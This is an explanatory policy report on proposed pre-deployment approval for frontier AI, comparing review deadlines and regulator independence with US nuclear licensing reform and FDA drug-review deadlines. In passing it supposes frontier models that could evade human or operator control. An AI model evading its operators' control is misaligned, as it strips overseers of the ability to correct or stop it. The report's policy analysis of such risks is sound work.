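# Review Deadlines and Regulator Independence in Proposed Approval Regimes for Frontier AI

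## What is pre-deployment approval, and what does a review clock measure?

Pre-deployment approval means that a developer may not release an AI model until a public body permits it. Governments already require such approval for new medicines and nuclear reactors. The proposals for AI cover only the most capable systems, or "frontier AI models". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, hacking on a catastrophic scale and evading human control.

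As of December 2026, no US federal law required pre-deployment approval for AI. Testing takes time and developers release new models every few months, so under any such requirement someone has to decide how long the reviewer gets and what happens if the review isn't finished by then.

Three public bodies come up often in the debate. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Nobody may build or run such a reactor there without its permission.

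The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. By November 2026 its official name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the agreements predate the new name.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers of the results, but it does not mention any power to stop a release when describing its work.

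### Four arrangements

Calls for government testing of AI differ in what they would let the government do if a developer refuses to cooperate or the test results are bad.

Under voluntary testing, a company can decline to take part, and it can release its model whatever the testers find. CAISI and UK AISI both work on this basis. The tests can still be thorough. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, keeps testing voluntary. Its section 3(c), as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), rules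 out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Mandatory notification requires a developer to tell the government that a model exists or will soon be released, and to provide specified facts about it. This gives the government only information. Anderljung and colleagues proposed such registration and reporting duties for frontier AI, and pointed to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose financial information quarterly and annually.

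With mandatory access, the developer must also let testers examine the model before release, but still decides whether to release it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Whether that requirement would give government testers access depends on who does the evaluation.

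If approval carries the power to block, a model stays unreleased by default until the reviewer agrees. Notification and access duties can carry penalties too, but only after a violation. For example, a regulator might fine a company that ignores safety standards or publish its name. A licence sets conditions that must be met before release. In the version Anderljung and colleagues described, a developer would get and keep a licence to deploy a model widely by showing that it met a specified set of safety standards.

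The difference matters for deadlines because a developer can launch before a slow tester under a voluntary agreement has finished, but must wait for a slow licensing body to decide, possibly for a long time.

Governments do not always fit one of these categories. In the same summer as the voluntary order, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It did so without a standing approval regime.

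### The parts of a review clock

A review clock is the legally counted time within which a reviewer must act. It stops when the reviewer decides or the legal time limit runs out. A testing window, by contrast, is the number of days between a tester's first access to a model and the developer's planned release date.

The applicant first submits its documents. The regulator then conducts an acceptance review to check that the application is complete enough to work on. At the NRC, staff assign a docket number and begin the technical review only if the application passes this check. The clock commonly starts at that point, so the time an applicant spends fixing an incomplete application does not count against the regulator. The clock can later stop for a stated reason, such as information the applicant has yet to provide. Lawyers call this tolling. The clock ends when the regulator makes a decision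 or when time runs out, in which case the expiry rule determines what happens next.

The length of a review depends on when the count starts and stops, as the NRC's review of the APR1400, a South Korean reactor design, shows. The NRC acknowledged receipt of the application on 2 February 2015, accepted it on 4 March, and sent the applicant a review schedule on 2 June. Staff then worked through six phases, including two rounds of comment from the commission's outside safety advisers, and issued the final safety evaluation in September 2018. The time from acceptance to evaluation was 42 months, the same period that the NRC's schedules allowed for designs of this type before 2025. But the commission certifies a reactor design by writing it into its regulations, and that rulemaking still lay ahead. Counting from filing to certification, as an applicant might, would therefore give a longer but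 equally valid figure.

Suspended reviews also make average review times harder to calculate. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the Combined License Application for Grand Gulf*, a proposed reactor in Mississippi, shows that the application arrived in late February 2008, passed acceptance review by mid-April, and had prompted the first formal requests for information by the end of December. The next phase is marked "Suspended", and the phases after it have no dates. Anyone calculating an average has to decide whether to count this review as ten months, count it as many years, or leave it out.

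Two review deadlines of the same length can cover different parts of the process. The NRC now works to an 18-month milestone for new reactor licences, which runs from the end of acceptance review to the final safety evaluation. Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, also calls for 18 months for an application to build and operate a new reactor, but it counts from the first required step in the process to the final decision. The second deadline is tighter because it also includes the acceptance review and everything after the safety evaluation. A proposed 60-day deadline for reviewing frontier AI is therefore incomplete without a definition of what starts, pauses and ends the count.

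It also needs an expiry rule. Three are usual:

- **Silence permits release.** Companies that notify the US government of a large merger may close the deal once a waiting period, usually 30 days, has run out, unless the authorities have asked for more information or gone to court.
- **Silence forbids release.** A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, however late the approval comes.
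- **A missed date only triggers a report.** Under a 2019 statute, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, the NRC has reporting duties if it issues a safety evaluation later than its own schedule.

The reporting rule is usually combined with a rule that the applicant may not proceed until the regulator approves. If a reactor company's review runs late, the company still has no licence, but the regulator is under more pressure because it must explain the delay to others in a report.

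### Independence from whom?

A deadline pushes a reviewer to finish, but it helps only if the reviewer remains free to refuse approval. Two parties might take that freedom away, and protecting the reviewer from one does not protect it from the other.

Independence from developers means that the companies under review cannot steer the result through money, staff, control of information or the prospect of a job. This is difficult in AI because much of the relevant expertise comes from the companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute's research leaders include people who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These backgrounds don't prove bias, and hiring people who know less would do little to help. Anderljung and colleagues, including Leung, who was then at OpenAI, warned that a regulator without enough expertise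 depends on the industry for its understanding, which makes it easier for the industry to influence the regulator to serve its interests (regulatory capture). Their proposed remedies included compulsory "cooling off" periods before a former regulator may work for a regulated company.

A regulator is independent from the President if the White House cannot dictate its decision in a case or punish officials for a decision it dislikes. The traditional American safeguard is removal protection, a law that lets the President dismiss an official only for stated causes.

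CAISI's recent history shows why people worry about this. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The sources were anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions, so the details remain uncertain. It is better established that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that the centre stopped publishing its test reports. Critics fear that it might soften findings to suit the administration or the industry. Others think being close to the President could bring it attention and money, which it needs, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

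A commission with firm legal protection from the President could still depend on industry for staff and information. An office that takes orders from the White House could be strict with companies, or strict with some and lenient with others. In Britain, the equivalent concern is independence from ministers. UK AISI is part of a ministry, and its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister.

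### Where the idea of licensing came from

Licensing frontier AI became a prominent proposal in Washington on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". When pressed for specifics, he asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, a set of tests that models must pass before deployment, and independent audits (Hendrix, 2023). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's and an agency able to recall products already on the market, but neither he nor Altman included a time limit.

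Christina Montgomery of IBM, however, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman replied that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023. Still, the law firm Pillsbury counted Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency.

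*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and developed the idea more carefully. Its contributors came from universities and think tanks but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues held that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the systems of the day could be excessive. They also saw a gap in any scheme that begins at release, because a model can be stolen before then and the developer may already be using it internally. They therefore suggested a second licence for development, comparable to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before it can be tested. They acknowledged drawbacks, including rules that become fixed too early and an advantage for large companies that can afford to comply.

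In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body as the first of its five pillars. The framework would have covered companies that develop sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The law firm Crowell & Moring explained that the new body could have audited companies seeking licences. Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, but Congress did not enact the licensing regime.

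Fortune (2025) described Altman's May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. That same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a place where companies could have a model checked, and added "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). By May 2026 the administration was weighing pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the order it issued a month later provided only for voluntary access.

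### Why nuclear power is the comparison

Senator Lindsey Graham drew the parallel with nuclear power at the 2023 hearing, saying that people cannot simply decide to build a nuclear plant, because a commission governs how they build it and issues the licence. Drugs, mergers and aircraft also offer comparisons, which are better for some questions. Nuclear power differs from them in the recent history of its regulator.

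For years the industry's supporters accused the NRC of slowness. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, urged it to cut reviews to between 18 and 24 months, when its schedules for new reactors ran to 30 months or more. The group also put some of the blame on companies, and told them to submit better-sized applications. Congress then pressed for speed in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and President Trump did so more forcefully in Executive Order 14300. That order also challenged the commission's independence by directing it to rewrite its regulations with the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House, and a team from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

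An AI licensing body could expect similar treatment, probably sooner, since its applicants would measure delay in weeks. The nuclear time limits would not suit AI, because a reactor design can still be worth building after three and a half years of review, while a frontier model would be several generations out of date.

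## What did nuclear licensing reform do to review deadlines?

Between 2019 and 2026, Congress and President Trump repeatedly pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to finish its reviews sooner. The target for evaluating a new reactor design fell from 42 months, for a design like the APR1400, to 18 months. But by December 2026 the NRC had not adopted the binding decision deadlines that Trump had ordered, and none of the reforms allowed a company to start building a reactor just because its review was late.

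### From schedules to deadlines

The U.S. *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* of 2019 gave the NRC 180 days to write milestone schedules for the work applicants request, from new licences to small amendments. If staff miss the date for a final safety evaluation, the agency's executive director must tell the commissioners within 30 days. If the delay runs longer, the agency must send Congress a report with a detailed explanation and a plan for finishing. The act attaches no other penalty to a late evaluation. Because the NRC chooses how long its schedules are, a cautious regulator could avoid these reports by setting later deadlines.

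Congress tightened these rules in the ADVANCE Act (*Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act of 2024*). The NRC must now report to Congress when an evaluation is 90 days late, instead of 180. It must also reassess its schedules at least every three years and make them as efficient as it reasonably can.

Congress itself set the deadlines for one relatively easy type of application. The application must be for a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor. The NRC must already have certified the design or licensed a very similar one, and the site must be at or next to a current or former commercial nuclear plant. From docketing, the NRC has 18 months to finish its safety and environmental reviews, two years to complete any hearings, and 25 months to make a final decision. Even these deadlines apply only "to the maximum extent practicable",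 and missing one leads to the same notices and reports as a missed milestone.

The ADVANCE Act also gave the NRC ways to speed up reviews. The chairman may appoint up to 210 exceptionally well-qualified specialists outside the usual hiring rules and pay them more than the standard government scale. Staff can earn bonuses of up to $25,000, including for leading a "timely and efficient licensing review."

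In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told the NRC to replace its existing schedules, which he described as "nonbinding", with fixed deadlines. The NRC would have at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and at most one year to decide on an application to keep an existing reactor running. It was to set shorter deadlines where a reactor type or licensing route allowed.

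The President's order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on designs that nobody has built, which is surprisingly strict given that the ADVANCE Act allows 25 months for a familiar design on a familiar site. The two limits don't conflict, since the NRC can meet both by deciding within 18 months.

The NRC shortened its milestones to match the 12- and 18-month periods in the executive order Trump signed on 23 May 2025, effective that same day. It did not turn the milestones into fixed deadlines.

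### Start, finish and pauses

The NRC's 18-month milestone and the order's 18-month deadline can fall many months apart. Suppose a company applies on 1 January 2027 and the NRC accepts the application two months later. Staff would meet their milestone if they issued the final safety evaluation by 1 September 2028. If they issued it on that date, and hearings and the commission's decision then took the seven months that the ADVANCE Act allows, the company would receive its licence on 1 April 2029. A deadline of 18 months from filing to decision would have expired nine months earlier, on 1 July 2028.

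Part of this difference comes from when the count starts. Trump's order starts it at "the first required step in the regulatory process". Some commenters on the NRC's draft fee rule argued that this step is submitting an application. The NRC rejected this reading in its final rule, *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It decided that the first required step is its acceptance of a complete application, because until then it cannot estimate how much work the review will need.

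That is a sensible reason to wait before making an estimate, but waiting leaves the acceptance review out of the count, and NRC staff largely control how long that review lasts. The agency promised to use performance indicators and quarterly checks to keep acceptance reviews prompt. The count also excludes discussions before an application, which the NRC encourages because they tend to produce better applications. A company may therefore spend months working with the regulator before its official review begins.

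The final decision matters more to the applicant than the evaluation does, because the applicant cannot start building until the commission issues the permit or licence, sometimes after a hearing. Staff who must report only the date of the evaluation have less reason to hurry the steps after it. The NRC's fee rule, like the order, uses the final decision as the endpoint.

The order also lets the NRC pause, or toll, a deadline only for "applicant failure", a phrase that Trump did not define. The NRC defined it as action or inaction that a diligent applicant could reasonably control, that the NRC did not cause, and that will substantially delay the review or make it much more expensive. An applicant's request to pause the review can count, but a government shutdown on its own does not. The NRC's model letter for applicant failures, *Template Language for Written Communication of a New Fixed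 Fee Cap*, gives the example of a company that fails to answer requests for information on time.

Under this definition, if staff discover a hazard during a review that neither they nor a diligent applicant could have foreseen, it does not count as an applicant failure and the limit does not change. One commenter asked the NRC to recognise other grounds for raising a fee cap. The agency refused, arguing that applicants should pay more only when they caused the extra work. That is fair to the applicant, but the regulator then has to pay for investigating an unexpected safety problem.

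The main limits for a new reactor compare as follows:

| Limit | Starts | Ends | Length | If the NRC exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC milestone | End of acceptance review | Final safety evaluation | 18 months | Notice to commissioners, then a report to Congress |
| ADVANCE Act, known design at or beside a nuclear site | Docketing | Final decision | 25 months | Notice to commissioners, then a report to Congress |
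| Executive Order 14300 | "First required step" | Final decision | 18 months | Limits on the fees the NRC may collect |
| NRC fee cap | Acceptance of a complete application | Final decision | A sum of money | The NRC cannot bill for the extra work |

### The fee caps

The order's method of enforcement depends on an unusual arrangement in which the industry pays for most of the NRC's work. Congress gave the agency a budget of $971.5 million for the 2026 fiscal year and required it to recover about $818.8 million of that in fees. Applicants and others who request specific services pay $337 an hour, or $154 for applicants with advanced reactors. The NRC expected these service fees to bring in $188.2 million. Annual charges on licence holders supply the rest of the fee revenue.

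Trump argued in the order that hourly billing encourages delay, with "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". This is less convincing because Congress fixes the NRC's budget, and annual charges on existing licence holders cover whatever the service fees do not. Extra hours on one application therefore mostly shift costs from those licence holders to the applicant, rather than increasing the NRC's income. Still, the applicant pays more for a slow review, and under plain hourly billing the regulator loses no money.

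Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has had to give each applicant a fixed cap on the fees for its review. This is the lower of a general cap for that category of application and a cap tailored to the particular case. The NRC calculated the general caps from the cost of past reviews, adjusted them for inflation, removed outliers and subtracted the savings it expects from the reforms. If a review exceeds its cap and the applicant isn't to blame, staff keep working, but the NRC can't charge the applicant for the excess or spread it among other licence holders. At the standard hourly rate, 1,000 hours over the cap would leave the agency $337,000 short.

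The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which had supported both statutes and the 2025 fee changes, objected that no law provides money to cover such a shortfall. The NRC replied that Congress requires it to recover its budget only as far as practicable and lets it exclude some activities from the calculation. Taxpayers would therefore probably cover the difference. The agency also called overruns unlikely. It may be right, but a cap that it never exceeds would put little pressure on it.

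A more basic weakness is that a fee cap limits the hours staff spend on an application, not the months the applicant waits. If an application sits untouched for three months, nobody bills time to it and it gets no closer to its cap. A quick, thorough review could therefore exceed the cap while a neglected one stays well below it.

Commenters asked the NRC why it was introducing fee caps before it had any deadlines for the caps to enforce. The agency answered that caps were useful on their own because they made costs predictable and encouraged efficiency. It added that if it adopts fixed deadlines, it will stop charging when a deadline passes, even if fees have not reached the cap. Delay would then cost the NRC money, though the agency would still finish the review.

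### What had changed by December 2026

Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. In March, officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May, NRC chairman Ho Nieh had conceded that some rules would be late. He blamed the processing of public comments and extra review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), as Power Magazine reported in *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

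The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years over each, but in May it was working on 33 at once. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that, as of 1 September, the agency planned to finish 15 of the order's rules in 2027. They include the main overhaul of reactor licensing, which the NRC (2026) proposed in July and expected to complete in late February.

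None of the rules in that timetable mentions decision deadlines in its title. On 1 December 2026, a week after the order's own deadline, the NRC still planned, according to its website, to set them in "a future rulemaking", with no date given. The agency had therefore created a way to enforce the deadlines before writing them.

The NRC can beat a deadline in other circumstances. Congress gave it until the end of 2027 to write Part 53, a set of licensing rules that suits many reactor types, and it finished in March 2026, about 21 months early. But that was one project with a generous deadline, while the order required more than two dozen rules in a year and a half. A deadline that looks reasonable for one task can become unrealistic when many arrive together, and the same would be true if many applications arrived at once.

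The evidence that reviews themselves have become faster is encouraging but limited. In a press release marking the order's first anniversary, the NRC (2026) reported that it had renewed the licence of the Robinson nuclear plant in under 12 months, its fastest renewal review ever. The release does not give the start date used for that count. Some of the time saved on such renewals comes from leaving out a step. According to Power Magazine, the agency has sped them up partly by preparing shorter environmental assessments, which do not require it to publish a draft for public comment.

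The NRC's other prominent example is TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, which received the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. The anniversary release gives no review time for the permit. The permit is also an incomplete test of the 18-month target in the President's order, which is meant to cover both construction and operation, because TerraPower still needs a separate licence to run the plant.

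It was also too early to judge the shorter milestones. Even if the NRC had accepted a new reactor application on the day the milestones took effect, the safety evaluation would not have been due until 23 November 2026, so the achievements the agency celebrated in May could not show whether it would routinely meet an 18-month schedule.

### Arguments over speed

The reformers' central argument is that delay also causes harm. In the order, Trump pointed out that a country with too few reactors gets its power from other sources, which carry risks such as pollution. A regulator that considers only the dangers of the reactor under review will miss those risks. He blamed the NRC for a collapse in construction. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The White House's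 *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* attributed the failure to an "overly risk-averse culture".

The point about hidden costs is strong, and it applies to any regulator that gets more blame for accidents than for delays. The construction figures are weaker evidence, because they show that companies stopped completing reactors but not how much of that was due to slow licensing. Nieh told reporters that new plants depend on financing, supply chains, workers and a business case, and that the NRC's job is to be ready when those are in place.

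Reformers also expect deadlines to improve the reviews. The NRC argued that fee caps would push its staff to identify the important safety issues early and spend less time on minor ones. Applicants would have a reason to submit complete applications and answer questions promptly. This is plausible, especially where past reviews were slow because documents went unanswered.

Critics worry that staff will meet the deadlines by cutting safety work. Some commenters on the fee rule predicted that staff would avoid tasks likely to exceed the cap, and that applicants would prolong their dealings with the NRC. The agency rejected both predictions. Its definition of applicant failure does discourage serious delays, but a company can cause minor ones without meeting the definition, which covers only substantial delays or significant extra costs.

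The ADVANCE Act also required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, said in a statement quoted by Utility Dive that the change directs the NRC to enforce "only the bare minimum level of regulation". Lyman was not discussing deadlines, but the two changes could reinforce each other, since both give reviewers a reason to drop questions they are not sure are necessary.

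Staff losses add to the concern. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer full-time staff in its direct mission work in 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of resignations. Trump's order called for further job cuts but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. It also directed the NRC to reduce its outside safety advisers to the legal minimum and reserve their attention for truly novel or noteworthy issues. But Congress raised the agency's budget by $27.4 million, largely to support advanced reactor licensing.

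NRC leaders deny that safety has suffered. "We are not rushing our work," Nieh said, adding that the agency had been developing much of the technical basis for its new rules for more than a decade. David Curtis, a senior NRC official, said in March that the commissioners had enough time and had kept their independence. Both men were defending their own agency, which the President had ordered to speed up, so their assurances can't settle whether safety has suffered.

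The disagreement is about how staff used the months that the NRC is now cutting from reviews. A deadline reduces safety only a little if staff spent that time waiting for answers or repeating analysis, but more if they spent it finding real faults. The speed of a review does not show which is true. It would be more informative to compare the faults that emerge after approval in plants reviewed under the old and new schedules, but most of the new plants will not be running for years.

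### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that if a law on frontier models leaves a deadline's starting point vague, the reviewing body can decide when the deadline starts. Trump apparently set a clear limit of 18 months from the first required step, but the NRC then decided that this step came after its own acceptance review. The distinction between a technical evaluation and a final decision also matters for AI, because a developer with a favourable test report still can't release a model that needs final approval.

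The definition of applicant failure could also work for AI with few changes. A developer that gives testers access late or doesn't answer their questions causes a delay it could have avoided. But it would be dangerous to make applicant failure the only ground for stopping the clock. Testers examine a new model partly to find abilities its developer did not expect, and this rule would penalise them for finding one by giving them no extra time.

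Fee caps would be harder to copy in an AI approval regime. They put pressure on the NRC because it bills applicants by the hour, and a body funded from general taxation would have no such income to lose. The NRC has also struggled to do everything on the President's timetable, even with a budget nearly 100 times CAISI's $10 million. If a very small reviewer were given a short deadline without more staff, the main effect would be that it left more of its work undone.

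The NRC also has a long record of similar reviews, which no AI regulator has yet. It used that record to estimate how many hours each type of application should take. It lacked the data to set separate caps for applications under the new Part 53, so it put off doing so until it had some experience. The first deadline for AI reviews would involve more guesswork, so the ADVANCE Act's requirement to revisit schedules would be worth borrowing. Three years between revisions would be far too long for AI, however.

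One careful review at the start covers much more of a reactor's working life than of an AI model's. A reactor design stays largely fixed once the NRC has approved it, and several plants can use the same design. Owners who want to change a licence must apply for an amendment, for which the NRC's milestone at operating reactors is usually 12 months, or one month in an emergency. AI developers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards within weeks.

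Approving a reactor also has less immediate consequences than approving an AI model. A company with a combined licence still has to spend years building the plant, and inspectors can find mistakes during that time. A finished AI model can reach millions of users on the day the reviewer approves it, so there is much less time to correct a hasty decision.

Finally, engineers understand the hazards of reactors better than those of frontier AI. The central danger is a release of radioactive material, and engineers can estimate how much might escape and what dose people nearby would receive. A proposed NRC rule for very small reactors uses a dose of one rem at the site's boundary as a condition of eligibility. Experts still disagree about how much harm low doses do, and Trump's order told the NRC to reconsider its model of that harm, but they can at least measure the doses in the same units.

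The danger of an AI model that can write malware, assist with biological weapons or evade its operators' control has no similar unit of measurement. Testers can report what they got the model to do in the time available, but failing to produce dangerous behaviour in two weeks does not prove that a determined user would fail in two months. A reactor review can end when staff have worked through a known list of safety requirements, whereas AI testers may always have something else worth trying, so the deadline will often determine how thoroughly they test.

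## Should an AI review have a statutory deadline, and what should happen when it passes?

Congress could give an AI reviewer a fixed number of days, or let it take as long as it thinks each model needs. The best evidence comes from the FDA, which had no time limit for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before 1992 and has worked to target dates since. By one estimate, the faster reviews did patients more good than harm. But several studies found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

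### Why set a deadline

An agency can hurt a company by delaying a decision, even if it never refuses the company anything. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) points out that agencies also make policy by waiting to decide. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained about how slowly it approved drugs, not about the drugs it rejected. Congress could punish a slow agency by cutting its budget, but that might make it slower still, whereas a deadline addresses the delay directly.

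Deadlines also help companies plan. A developer that knows its review will end within 30 days can reserve computing capacity and make promises to customers. Without a deadline, a developer could lose a lead of a few months over competitors while it waits.

Without a deadline, the reviewer has a lot of power over competition. It could approve one company's model in a week and leave a rival's waiting for three months, and the rival would struggle to prove that this was deliberate. Setting the same deadline for every company limits this favouritism, although the reviewer could still finish early for a company it liked.

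The FDA's record suggests that the gains from speed can be large. Under a 1992 law and its renewals, the agency aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within a set time, now ten months for most and six for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost.

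Not all of this benefit came from the deadlines, because the same law paid for more reviewers. The estimate of losses covers only drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide, and anyone who wants to abolish deadlines has to account for the patients who would wait longer.

### Why deadlines can be dangerous

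The main objection to a deadline is that a reviewer under time pressure will approve things it should have examined further. Carpenter and colleagues explain why this could happen even at a conscientious agency. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the punishment comes quickly. A bad approval may not come to light for years, if ever, and people may not trace it back to a hurried review.

A single deadline also gives reviewers the same amount of time for every product, whatever its risks. Thirty days might be far more than a small update to a familiar chatbot needs, but far too little for a model with hacking abilities that testers have never seen before. Reviewers can finish the easy case early, but doing so doesn't extend the deadline for the hard one.

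### What happened to drugs approved near the deadline

In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its review deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before the deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant complete withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

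The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but replied that the FDA had missed many as well, and he released his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Severe problems occurred in 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

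That is roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The odds of a severe problem were therefore about 3.4 times as high near the deadline, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 7.9. This estimate uses the rounded percentages and does not adjust for other differences between the drugs. The interval is wide because so few drugs had severe problems, and the true effect could be modest or very large.

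Carpenter and three other political scientists then did a longer study, in which they first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Priority drugs from before the deadlines showed no such peak. When Congress shortened the deadline for standard drugs from twelve months to ten, approvals in the tenth month also jumped, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

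The study followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, controlling for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status, the year of application and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These drugs also prompted more safety alerts. Companies were more likely to stop selling some of their dosage forms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

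Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happens in the final stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. The agency also consulted its advisory committees less often about drugs reviewed under deadlines than about earlier drugs. This evidence is only suggestive, but the final stage of an AI review would be vulnerable to the same rush. For example, testers might finish their experiments on time but leave only two days to decide which safeguards the model needs.

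FDA officials continued to dispute the findings. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the longer study contained several clear errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Two larger teams revisited the question in 2017 and reached different answers. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no association between when in the review a drug was approved and whether it later received a black box warning or was withdrawn. They concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen most of these problems from the information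 they had.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), however, did find a link between near-deadline approval and later safety events. They studied all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them for a median of 11.7 years. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the event rate of other products (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Products that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the event rate of the rest (rate ratio 0.46, interval 0.24 to 0.87).

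The two teams counted different events, which may explain part of their disagreement. Nearly half of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues recorded were FDA safety communications, which Schick's FDA team left out. With this narrower measure, the FDA team had only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new warnings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

There is strong evidence that deadlines change when drugs are approved, and moderate evidence that drugs approved at the last minute are less safe. It is less clear that rushing makes the drugs less safe. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue over doubtful ones until the last week, and the doubtful ones would have had more problems anyway. That would also explain why quick reviews had such good results. Either way, an approval on the final day is a warning sign, and an AI regulator could watch models approved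 that late more closely after release.

Abolishing the deadline would not stop regulators from rushing approvals. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. No formal target explained this, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators were trying to finish pending work before the new year.

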